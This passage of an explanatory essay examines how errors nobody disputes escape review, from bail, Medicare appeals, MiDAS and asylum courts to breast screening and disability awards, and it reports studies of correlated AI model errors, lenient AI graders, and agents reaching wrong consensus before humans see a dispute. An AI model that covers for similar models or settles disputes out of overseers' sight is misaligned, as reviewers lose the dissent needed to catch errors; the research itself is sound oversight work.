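Machine-learning researchers call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. A model trained on these outcomes therefore has data only on the people whom earlier judges chose to release, and those judges may have acted on things that the data leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

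In the delivery example, the missing outcomes belong to cases that never reached a human. Suppose both agents misread arrival times logged in another time zone in the same way, so they agree and no reviewer sees those cases. A model trained on the reviewers' rulings to predict which decisions are wrong will have no examples of this mistake and may score the deliveries as low risk. If the company uses that score to choose cases for review, it will never send these deliveries to a human, and each new round of training data will have the same gap.

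Researchers can partly remedy this by using differences in leniency between judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applied this method to New York City. It started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. A model then chose which of them to jail as well, until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge, and the researchers compared the crime rates. In their simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

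The method works only if the judges receive similar cases. A company could arrange that by assigning deliveries to its reviewers at random. If one reviewer opens 5% of the files and another opens 10%, the second reviewer's extra cases give some idea of what the first one missed. To learn about the 90% that neither would open, the company would need a random audit.

### Review that depends on an objection

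Medicare Advantage insurers often require approval before a treatment, and a refusal is reconsidered only if somebody appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

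Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal, of which 93 succeeded and 22 failed. Nobody looked again at the other 885. If every successful appeal counts as an error, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were right, to 97.8%, if none were. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range. The true share could even be below 9.3%, because KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse at first.

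If people appealed only their strongest cases, appeals should succeed most often where few people appeal. KFF's figures only partly fit this pattern. The figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run version, are from 2022, the last year with comparable data.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
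| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser (2024) | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment (2022) | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Traditional Medicare, outpatient hospital services (2022) | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport (2022) | 19.6% | 26.3% |

Few people appealed over medical equipment, and most of those who did won. But Kaiser had about the lowest appeal rate in Medicare Advantage and also the lowest success rate. Success rates combine the effects of differences in what insurers refuse, how they handle appeals and how hard it is to file one.

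The trend over time is more informative. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate stayed above 80% every year. If the 2019 appeals had been the strongest cases, the additional ones should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped. This hints that many unappealed refusals resemble the appealed ones, though the mix of patients and treatments also changed. A company could test this deliberately by halving the objection deposit for a random half of its suppliers and checking whether the additional objections succeed as often as the usual ones.

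Michigan learned what was in its uncontested fraud decisions only after they had done harm. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks they claimed to be out of work. The system sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud by default, with a penalty of up to four times the money in question. They then had 30 days to appeal a decision many of them had never seen.

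The agency later reviewed the fraud findings, including those nobody had appealed. An early check of 22,427 automatic findings found that 93% were wrong. A fuller count put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 automatic findings and 44% for another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. MiDAS had treated silence as an admission of guilt, and for a long time the lack of appeals made its findings look sound. The 44% error rate also shows that adding a person to the process does not by itself amount to a real review.

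### Inconsistency among judges nobody checks

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how US immigration judges in the same city decided asylum claims from people of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences in the applicants are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because courts generally assigned cases without regard to their merits. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges.

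A gap like this sets a minimum error rate, even if nobody knows the right answer in any single case. If the two Miami judges had similar caseloads, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have received different answers from them. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of those cases, so the judges' average error rate was at least 41.5%. The calculation assumes that each claim has one right answer, and a small caseload could exaggerate the gap. A company could estimate the same minimum for its own agents without waiting for anyone to object. It would assign deliveries to them at random and compare how often each one finds a delivery late.

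Immigrants who lose before a judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department. The Board's caseload grew from fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 to more than 28,000 in 1998, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). Panels of three had usually decided cases, but in 1999 the department let a single Board member affirm some decisions without giving reasons. In 2002 it made this mandatory for every case that met the criteria and, as part of the same reform, cut the Board from 23 positions to 11.

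The Board decided more cases, but *Refugee Roulette* found that it ruled for asylum seekers much less often after the change. Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005) found that the share of Board decisions challenged in the federal courts of appeals rose from about 5% to about 25%. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court had reversed the Board in 40% of the Board decisions it reviewed on the merits over the past year, and that immigration rulings had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice". The 2002 change can't be blamed for the gaps between individual judges, because those data begin earlier. But the Board had stopped giving reasons in many cases, so judges could learn little from those decisions.

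The department now wants the Board to choose its cases, much as the Supreme Court does. Under a February 2026 interim rule, the Board would dismiss nearly every new appeal within 15 days unless a majority of its permanent members voted to hear it. That test is stricter than the Supreme Court's, which requires only four votes. The day before the rule was due to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down much of it because the department had not asked for public comments first (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, 2026).

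The department has since taken comments and issued a final rule that reinstates limits the court had removed (Valdez, 2026, *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*). The rule was published on 17 November 2026 and takes effect on 17 December, according to NoticeWatch's register entry, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argues that the rule denies people a fair hearing.

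The department defends dismissal by default partly by arguing that the Board "generally agrees" with the judges below. Its evidence is that between October 2023 and September 2025, the Board upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 1 in 450. This figure is the opposite of the Medicare Advantage one but has the same weakness. It leaves out cases that the Board sent back to the judge, some of which may have contained errors. It also depends on how closely the Board reviewed the appeals. The Board had let stand many of the decisions that Posner's court reversed in 2005.

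The department's better argument is its backlog, which grew from 37,285 pending appeals to 202,946 in ten years. It says that quick dismissal lets people reach a federal court sooner, and it does not expect many more of them to go there over time. That expectation looks optimistic given what happened after 2002. Unlike immigrants, the government cannot take its losses to a federal court, so when the Board dismisses a government appeal, a judge's mistake in the immigrant's favour becomes final unless the Attorney General steps in.

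Congress has also raised the fee for an appeal to the Board to $900, though people can ask the Board to waive it. The department reports that the increase has so far had no appreciable effect on the number of appeals. People facing deportation will pay a great deal for another hearing, or for the years of delay an appeal can bring. A deposit would screen out just as few of the agents' objections if objecting let a principal delay a large payment.

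### When the parties make peace

Two parties can also make an outcome final by agreeing to it. In the early 1980s many American judges and lawyers wanted more lawsuits to settle, to save time and money. Owen Fiss attacked the idea in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that supporters of settlement imagine two neighbours of roughly equal strength, when many lawsuits set an individual against a company or a government. An injured worker who needs money for rent may accept far less than a court would award. The people who sign may also lack real authority to speak for those they bind, such as the members of a large group. And if circumstances change, a judge who never heard the evidence has little basis for adjusting the terms.

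Fiss's main objection to settlement concerned people outside the dispute. He thought a court's job was to interpret public values and give them force, which is different from making peace between the parties. "Parties might settle while leaving justice undone," he wrote. Settling a school segregation case, for example, could end the dispute but leave the schools unequal.

McThenia and Shaffer answered in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss had mistaken the aim of the movement he attacked. They argued that its best advocates wanted to repair relationships, which a judgment often cannot do, and that people find justice in their communities more often than they get it from the state. Carrie Menkel-Meadow defended settlement "in some cases" in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995). She argued that a court usually has to declare a winner, while the parties, whose dispute it is, can invent a solution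 that suits both. Defenders of settlement can add that a trial does not remove inequality either, since the richer side also has the better lawyers.

The replies are persuasive for a dispute that affects only the people who settle it, but less so for one that agents face every day. If the buyer's and the supplier's agents split the $20 fee each time a truck arrives at 5:05, both save time, but nobody ever rules on whether 5:05 is late. The weaker party's agent may give way every time without its principal noticing. Fiss's worry about authority also applies, because a principal who told an agent to close deals did not necessarily agree to give up claims.

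In the Priest-Klein model, parties settle the clear cases and fight over the close ones, so the public still gets a ruling wherever the law is uncertain. But in the malpractice study, the claims that involved real medical errors were the ones that rarely went to trial, and a hospital that settles each of them privately can repeat the mistake. A company can reduce this risk and still let its agents settle if it records the complaint and the terms each time. A reviewer could then see that one supplier had paid to settle the same complaint 40 times, even though no case had ever come up for a decision.

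## How often AI models agree on the same wrong answer

If two agents make the same mistake about a delivery, neither complains, so there is no dispute to record. To find out how often this happens, researchers give models questions with known answers and compare their mistakes. In tests of hundreds of models, the models shared far more mistakes than chance would produce.

### How shared errors shorten the queue

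Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate of false agreement between two models:

false agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) × √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two models' error rates. Gorbett and colleagues count errors on false claims only, so p<sub>1</sub> is the share of false claims the first model accepts. The product p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> is the expected overlap if the errors are independent. For example, if each model accepts 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims would be accepted by both. The correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and 1 if they always err on the same claims. The square roots measure how much each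 model's errors vary, and they convert the correlation into a share of claims.

The formula leads to a measure called coverage, the share of the more accurate model's errors that the second model exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − false agreement / min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>)

The term min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>) is the smaller of the two error rates. Coverage is 0 if the other model repeats every mistake the better one makes.

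The same algebra applies to any kind of error on a yes-or-no question, so it can be used to calculate how often both agents are wrong about the same delivery, which the delivery example left open. Each agent is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 daily deliveries. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the rate of false agreement is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 370 deliveries a day. Each agent also makes 630 mistakes that the other does not, so they disagree about 1,260 deliveries.

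| Correlation (ρ) | Shared errors a day | Disagreements a day | Coverage | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 370 | 1,260 | 63% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 640 | 720 | 36% | 6.9% |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.6, the number of mistakes that nobody disputes rises more than sixfold, even though neither agent becomes less accurate. Over the same range, the queue of disputes shrinks by 60%, so the 100 daily reviews cover 14% of the disputes instead of 6%. A manager who watched only the queue would think things were going well.

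The queue also shrinks when agents make fewer errors, and this can happen while their errors become more correlated. Suppose the company switches to newer models that are wrong only 5% of the time, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Disagreements fall by 70%, from 1,260 a day to 380, while shared errors fall only from 370 to 310.

### Tests on hundreds of models

Newer models may well follow this pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they picked the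 same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not correlations like ρ, which depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match, but on other questions they may not. Suppose the two agents had to sort each delivery into one of four categories, and both got the same 370 wrong. If they chose the same wrong category for 60% of those, 222 would pass as agreements and the other 148 would still show up as disputes.

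Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, were more likely to share wrong answers. More accurate models were also more likely to share them, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

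Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

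Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A company that uses one agent to check another should expect the most lenient grading when the two are most alike.

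More recent models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, two failing models picked at random would agree somewhat less often.

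Some of the hardest questions were unfair because the models lacked information they needed. Two concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. Agents in a company can make the same mistake for the same reason. If the file contains the old contract but not the amendment, two unrelated models will probably both apply the old terms.

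At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved alone. Disagreement is more useful for deciding when to call a human than for choosing an answer by vote, because one dissenting model is enough to prompt a review. Escalating every question on which the 15 models differed would have missed at most five wrong answers, since every model was wrong on only five questions. But it would have sent at least 205 of the 305 questions to a human. Comparing only two models would send fewer questions to a human but miss more errors.

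Adding models to a panel also brings less new information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60, so the correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 in the delivery example are realistic. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

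effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models, this comes to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6 votes.

All nine AI models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items. That answer was wrong on 29 of the 319 (9%), where "wrong" means different from the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so a rule that sends disagreements to a human reviewer would have caught those. The annotators were often divided themselves, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest models.

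### Why a model from another family helps only a little

An obvious remedy is to pair agents built on models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J). The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each judged the same claims, drawn from five data sets that covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews.

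Gorbett and colleagues took each model's verdict both from its ordinary yes-or-no output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. In the ordinary outputs, an average pair of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, partly because many of the models answer "yes" too readily. When the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did, the rate was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

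On average, a second model exposed only 39% of the better model's mistakes with one type of probe and 43% with another.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type of probe below, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the second. False agreement barely changed:

| Type of probe | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
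|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula explains why, since about half of the false agreement came from p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>, which stays the same however different the models are. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixed pairs did as well as same-family pairs with logistic probes and were still about one percentage point better with mass-mean probes. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

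Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors can increase the number of errors the two models share. On the simple factual claims, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false ones, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were weaker. In the delivery example, if the buyer switched to an agent that reduced the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 but was wrong 20% of the time, shared errors would rise from 370 to 440 a day. It is safer to test the actual pair on past deliveries with known outcomes and count the errors they share.

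These results come from models judging fixed claims. Errors may overlap more when one model checks what another has written, but Gorbett and colleagues did not test this.

### What contradictions can prove

Counting shared errors normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without one. They give each model two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". The model judges each statement separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept the pair have accepted the same false claim.

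Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those pairs they also both accept the true statement, so the check proves a false agreement rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and the check cannot distinguish these pairs from ones that both models judged correctly.

Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot catch every false agreement. If the true and false statements in a pair were swapped, two consistent models would go from right to wrong without changing their answers. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too readily, the check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements between their outputs, depending on the data set. With probes, it caught between 5% and 77%. It does worst on models trained to be consistent, because they rarely contradict themselves.

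The company in the delivery example could ask each agent, in separate questions, whether a truck arrived by 5 p.m. and whether it arrived after 5 p.m. This might expose an agent that tends to accept whatever it reads, because it would answer yes to both. It would not expose two agents that misread the time zone in the same way, since each would answer consistently. The check also requires that only one answer can be yes. If a delivery came in two trucks, one before 5 p.m. and one after, yes could be correct for both questions, and the check would wrongly report an error.

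The check gives a minimum number of false agreements but does not identify the rest. To look for them, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by the lower of the two probes' confidence levels. In the tenth with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. A detector trained on known false agreements did better with some probes, but often failed on unfamiliar material. On the data set about common misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, barely more than the 36% in a random sample. Both methods need access to a model's internal activity, which customers of closed commercial models do not have.

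### When agents settle a dispute before a human sees it

The agents discussed so far answered separately. Agents that can talk to each other may resolve a disagreement before any human learns of it, and the answer they agree on may still be wrong.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), using difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model answered alone, without being assigned a side, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right.

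The models then had up to five turns to work out the answer together. In each turn, a model read the other's reasoning, listed every point of conflict, decided which argument was stronger on each, and either kept its answer or switched to the other model's. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, acted as judge and gave the final answer. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ran debates in which each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

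The judges were right 62.1% of the time after a discussion and 49.2% after a debate. One of the two original answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and on average the debates did not help these judges choose. When the two models argued separately, with no interaction, the judges were right 57.0% of the time. Discussion improved on this, but always following the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. A company would need past results to identify that model.

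Both pairs agreed in at least 96% of cases. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 of 619 completed discussions ended in agreement, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of them.

Jiang and colleagues call a consensus on the wrong answer an agreement trap. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the right final answer in 390 of the 619 cases and the wrong one in 229, as calculated from its accuracy on each set of questions. Twelve disputes stayed open and the judge rejected two consensus answers, so between 215 and 231 of the 607 settled disputes (35% to 38%) ended on the wrong answer. In each of these, one of the models had started with the right answer and gave it up.

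The traps were most common on the hardest questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On 88 questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, the judge was right 38.6% of the time after a discussion, but 58.0% of the time when it read two separate arguments. GPT-4o gave way especially often, dropping its current answer in about 86% of its recorded moves.

The models' stated confidence would not have revealed their wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues scored each statement of confidence by its squared error, treating "high" as a 75% chance of being right. A model that was always highly confident and always wrong would score 0.56. When the models moved to a wrong answer or stuck to one, their average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, so they were often highly confident. Instructing the models to resist agreement also helped little, changing the results on one set of questions by only about one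 percentage point.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and all the judges were AI models. A human expert might be less willing to accept an agreed answer, or might benefit more from an open disagreement. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the disputing models, discussion beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate beat discussion by about three points for stronger ones. The models were also all trying to find the right answer, whereas a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent have reasons to hold out or trade concessions.

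### False consensus in simulated medical teams

Larger groups of agents can lose a correct answer in the same way. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six systems in which language models play medical specialists, discuss a case and give a joint answer. An AI auditor checked 14,400 runs on medical test questions for ten kinds of failure.

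In 98.4% of the runs, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of going back to the evidence. The initial view may be right, but repeating it gives a human reader no extra reason to trust the result. In 28.8% of the runs, the system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it. In one case, two agents gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the system followed a third because it was labeled "Radiology". That label comes from a prompt and isn't evidence that the agent reads scans better than the others.

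The system overrode a correct minority of agents in 5.1% of the runs. The rate was about 4% in the first round of decisions and 17% to 19% in the second and third. Part of this increase may be because easy cases finish early, leaving the harder ones for later rounds. In one example, an agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the final answer followed two others that had called them normal. A human who saw only that answer would not have known that an agent had disagreed.

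Agents can also disagree when their answers match. In another case, three agents chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A trigger would have missed this conflict if it compared only the answers, but might have caught it if it also compared the reasons, as the content moderation method in *Knowing When to Escalate* does.

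The exact rates are uncertain because the auditor was a language model. When medical experts checked a sample of its findings, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures it had missed among 200 other cases. Even so, Zhu and colleagues make a reasonable case for giving clinicians the vote count and the dissenting arguments as well as the answer.

### Keeping a record of the first answers

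Whether agents should discuss their disputes before a human sees them depends partly on how many disputes the reviewers can handle. In the delivery example, a correlation of 0.3 produces 1,260 disputes a day. Suppose the agents discussed them all, settled 98% and got 37% of those wrong, as the models did on the exam questions. About 25 disputes a day would still reach a human, and about 457 of the settled ones would be wrong. Deliveries would have different rates, but these numbers are useful for comparison.

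Without discussion, the reviewers could decide 100 of the 1,260 disputes. Deciding the other 1,160 by coin toss would get 580 wrong. Discussion would therefore reduce the number of mistakes while reviewers are this scarce. If the company had enough reviewers to decide every dispute, and they were right more often than the agents' settlements, discussion would lead to more mistakes.

The company can keep most of the benefit if it records each agent's answer before they talk. Only 25 disputes would remain open after discussion, so the reviewers would have time for 75 more cases a day. If they picked 75 settled disputes at random, they could expect to find about 28 mistakes, compared with about three in 75 deliveries on which the agents had agreed from the start. The first answers have to be independent, though, because an agent that can see the other's answer may simply copy it, and the dispute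 will never appear in the record.

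## What reviewers find when they check cases nobody disputed

A company has no answer key for its deliveries, so it can find false agreements only by having people check cases that nobody disputed. Hospitals, benefit agencies and courts have done this for years, with mixed results.

### Cancers that two radiologists missed

Breast screening programmes in Norway and Britain have two people read every mammogram. If the readers disagree about whether to call the woman back for tests, the decision goes to a further review, called consensus in Norway and arbitration in Britain. If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear and nobody looks at the images again.

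Unlike most mistakes, a missed tumour usually keeps growing, so some errors are discovered even though nobody disputed them. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screenings, after the programme has cleared the woman.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after screening. Two radiologists each scored every breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either sent the case to consensus.

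| Outcome of the screening | Women | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers saw nothing | 437,096 | 0 | 735 |
| Consensus dismissed the suspicion | 30,242 | 0 | 117 |
| Consensus called the woman back | 19,780 | 3,024 | 59 |

Disagreement was a valuable trigger for review. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, and about 1 in 51 disagreements led to a cancer diagnosis. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes a British unit where about 1 in 20 did. But four-fifths of the Norwegian interval cancers occurred in women whom both readers had cleared.

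Reviewers at the consensus meetings also made mistakes. Among women whose cases they dismissed, 3.9 per 1,000 later had interval cancers, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared. An objection can therefore still be informative after a reviewer rejects it. A company could keep rejected objections on file and review them again if the same supplier causes trouble later.

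Readers did not make a mistake in many of the 735 cancers, because the tumour was too small to see or had not yet formed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the images of 119 Swiss interval cancers found visible signs in 31% and nothing in the rest. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found visible signs in 20% to 25%. At those rates, both readers would have missed a visible cancer in roughly 150 to 230 of the Norwegian women.

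That is more than independent errors would produce. Both readers flagged 2,327 of the cancers found at screening and only one flagged the other 697, so each reader missed about 13% of the cancers that the other caught. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 52 cancers. The real number was perhaps three or four times that, although hindsight makes faint signs easier to see. People share errors too, because some tumours are hard for anyone to spot.

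Even so, a random second look at cleared mammograms would find only one visible missed interval cancer in about 1,900 to 3,000 cases. A radiologist with an hour to spare would do far more good by reviewing disagreements.

### When one of the readers is an AI

A second reader that makes different mistakes should expose more of the first reader's errors. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past screenings of 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the first radiologist's verdict and replaced the second radiologist with a Google AI tool. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the cases afresh. The records covered 39 months of follow-up, so the researchers knew which women later turned out to have cancer.

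Doctors diagnosed 371 cancers after the original screening, either before the next screening or at it. The original screening had missed these cancers, or they were not yet visible. The table shows how many of them each pair of readers flagged, calculated from the percentages Warren and colleagues report.

| | Two humans | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers that at least one reader flagged | 51 | 124 |
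| Later cancers still flagged after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The AI more than doubled the number of later cancers that reached the arbitrators, who then rejected most of them. Replacing the second radiologist cut reading time by an estimated 40%, even with 53% more arbitrations. But the final detection rate was not significantly better, at 49.2% of all cancers compared with 48.0%.

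The arbitrators had reasons to be sceptical. When the AI recommended calling back a healthy woman, they overruled it 74% of the time, and 93% of all the cases they saw involved no cancer. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of them with later cancers. Experts had marked the tumour's position for 84 of the 93. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84, and in 20 others it had marked the tumour along with places where there was nothing. Its output included no confidence score, and unlike the human readers, it could not compare the images with earlier ones.

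A company that pairs two very different agents could have the same experience. It would see more disputes, and more of them would concern real errors, but its reviewers would reject many good objections if the agents gave no evidence a person could check. An agent that objects to a delivery should at least point to the line in the gate record it thinks is wrong.

One of the two London centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted to call the woman back for further tests. Neither centre reviewed cases in which both readers gave the all-clear.

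### Benefits that nobody would appeal

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. People whose claims are denied can appeal, but those who receive an award by mistake have no reason to, and nobody else takes part in the case. Congress therefore requires the agency to check at least half of state offices' awards to adults before it pays them.

In the 2024 fiscal year, reviewers checked 354,496 of 691,173 awards, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. They returned 14,616 (4.1%) to the state offices for correction. The agency expected 5,707 (1.6%) to become refusals and about 3,100 of those refusals to stand after the claimants' appeals.

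Fewer than 1 review in 100 therefore made a lasting difference to the outcome, but the programme still paid for itself many times over, which fits the expected-value rule. The reviews, which included a few thousand checks on people already receiving benefits, cost about $207 each, counting appeals. They saved an average of nearly $2,600 each, because each award the agency stopped would have paid out roughly $290,000 over the claimant's lifetime.

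The unchecked awards may have a different error rate, because the agency did not check all types equally. It reviewed 72% of the awards that involved both of its disability programmes and 44% of those that involved only disability insurance. Mistakes were also more common in the first group, where 2.2% of reviewed awards became refusals, compared with 1.5% in the second.

A better estimate comes from the agency's random sample of awards made after a hearing before a judge, which people who lose at the state level can request. From 2011 to 2015, reviewers checked 26,177 of these awards, or 1.4% of the total, and questioned about one in five, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (2017).

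Most of the awards that reviewers questioned survived a second decision. In the 2011 sample, 190 of the 809 questioned cases ended in a refusal or dismissal. Those 190 were about 5% of all the awards reviewed that year. Judges and senior attorneys made 446,367 awards in 2011. If the sample was representative, about 23,000 of those awards would have failed a full review, and none of them would have been found through an appeal.

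Checking awards also harmed some claimants by making them wait. When reviewers sent a case back in 2011, the claimant waited an average of 342 days for a final decision, and by 2014 the average was 483 days. The agency has to start interim payments after 110 days, which reduces the harm. An agent's principal would similarly need to know whether to pay for a delivery while a reviewer was still checking it.

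A ruling also has to reach the system that sends the money. The agency failed to stop payments in nine of the 190 cases that ended in a refusal or dismissal. One claimant received more than $90,200 before payments stopped, nearly four years after a judge refused the claim.

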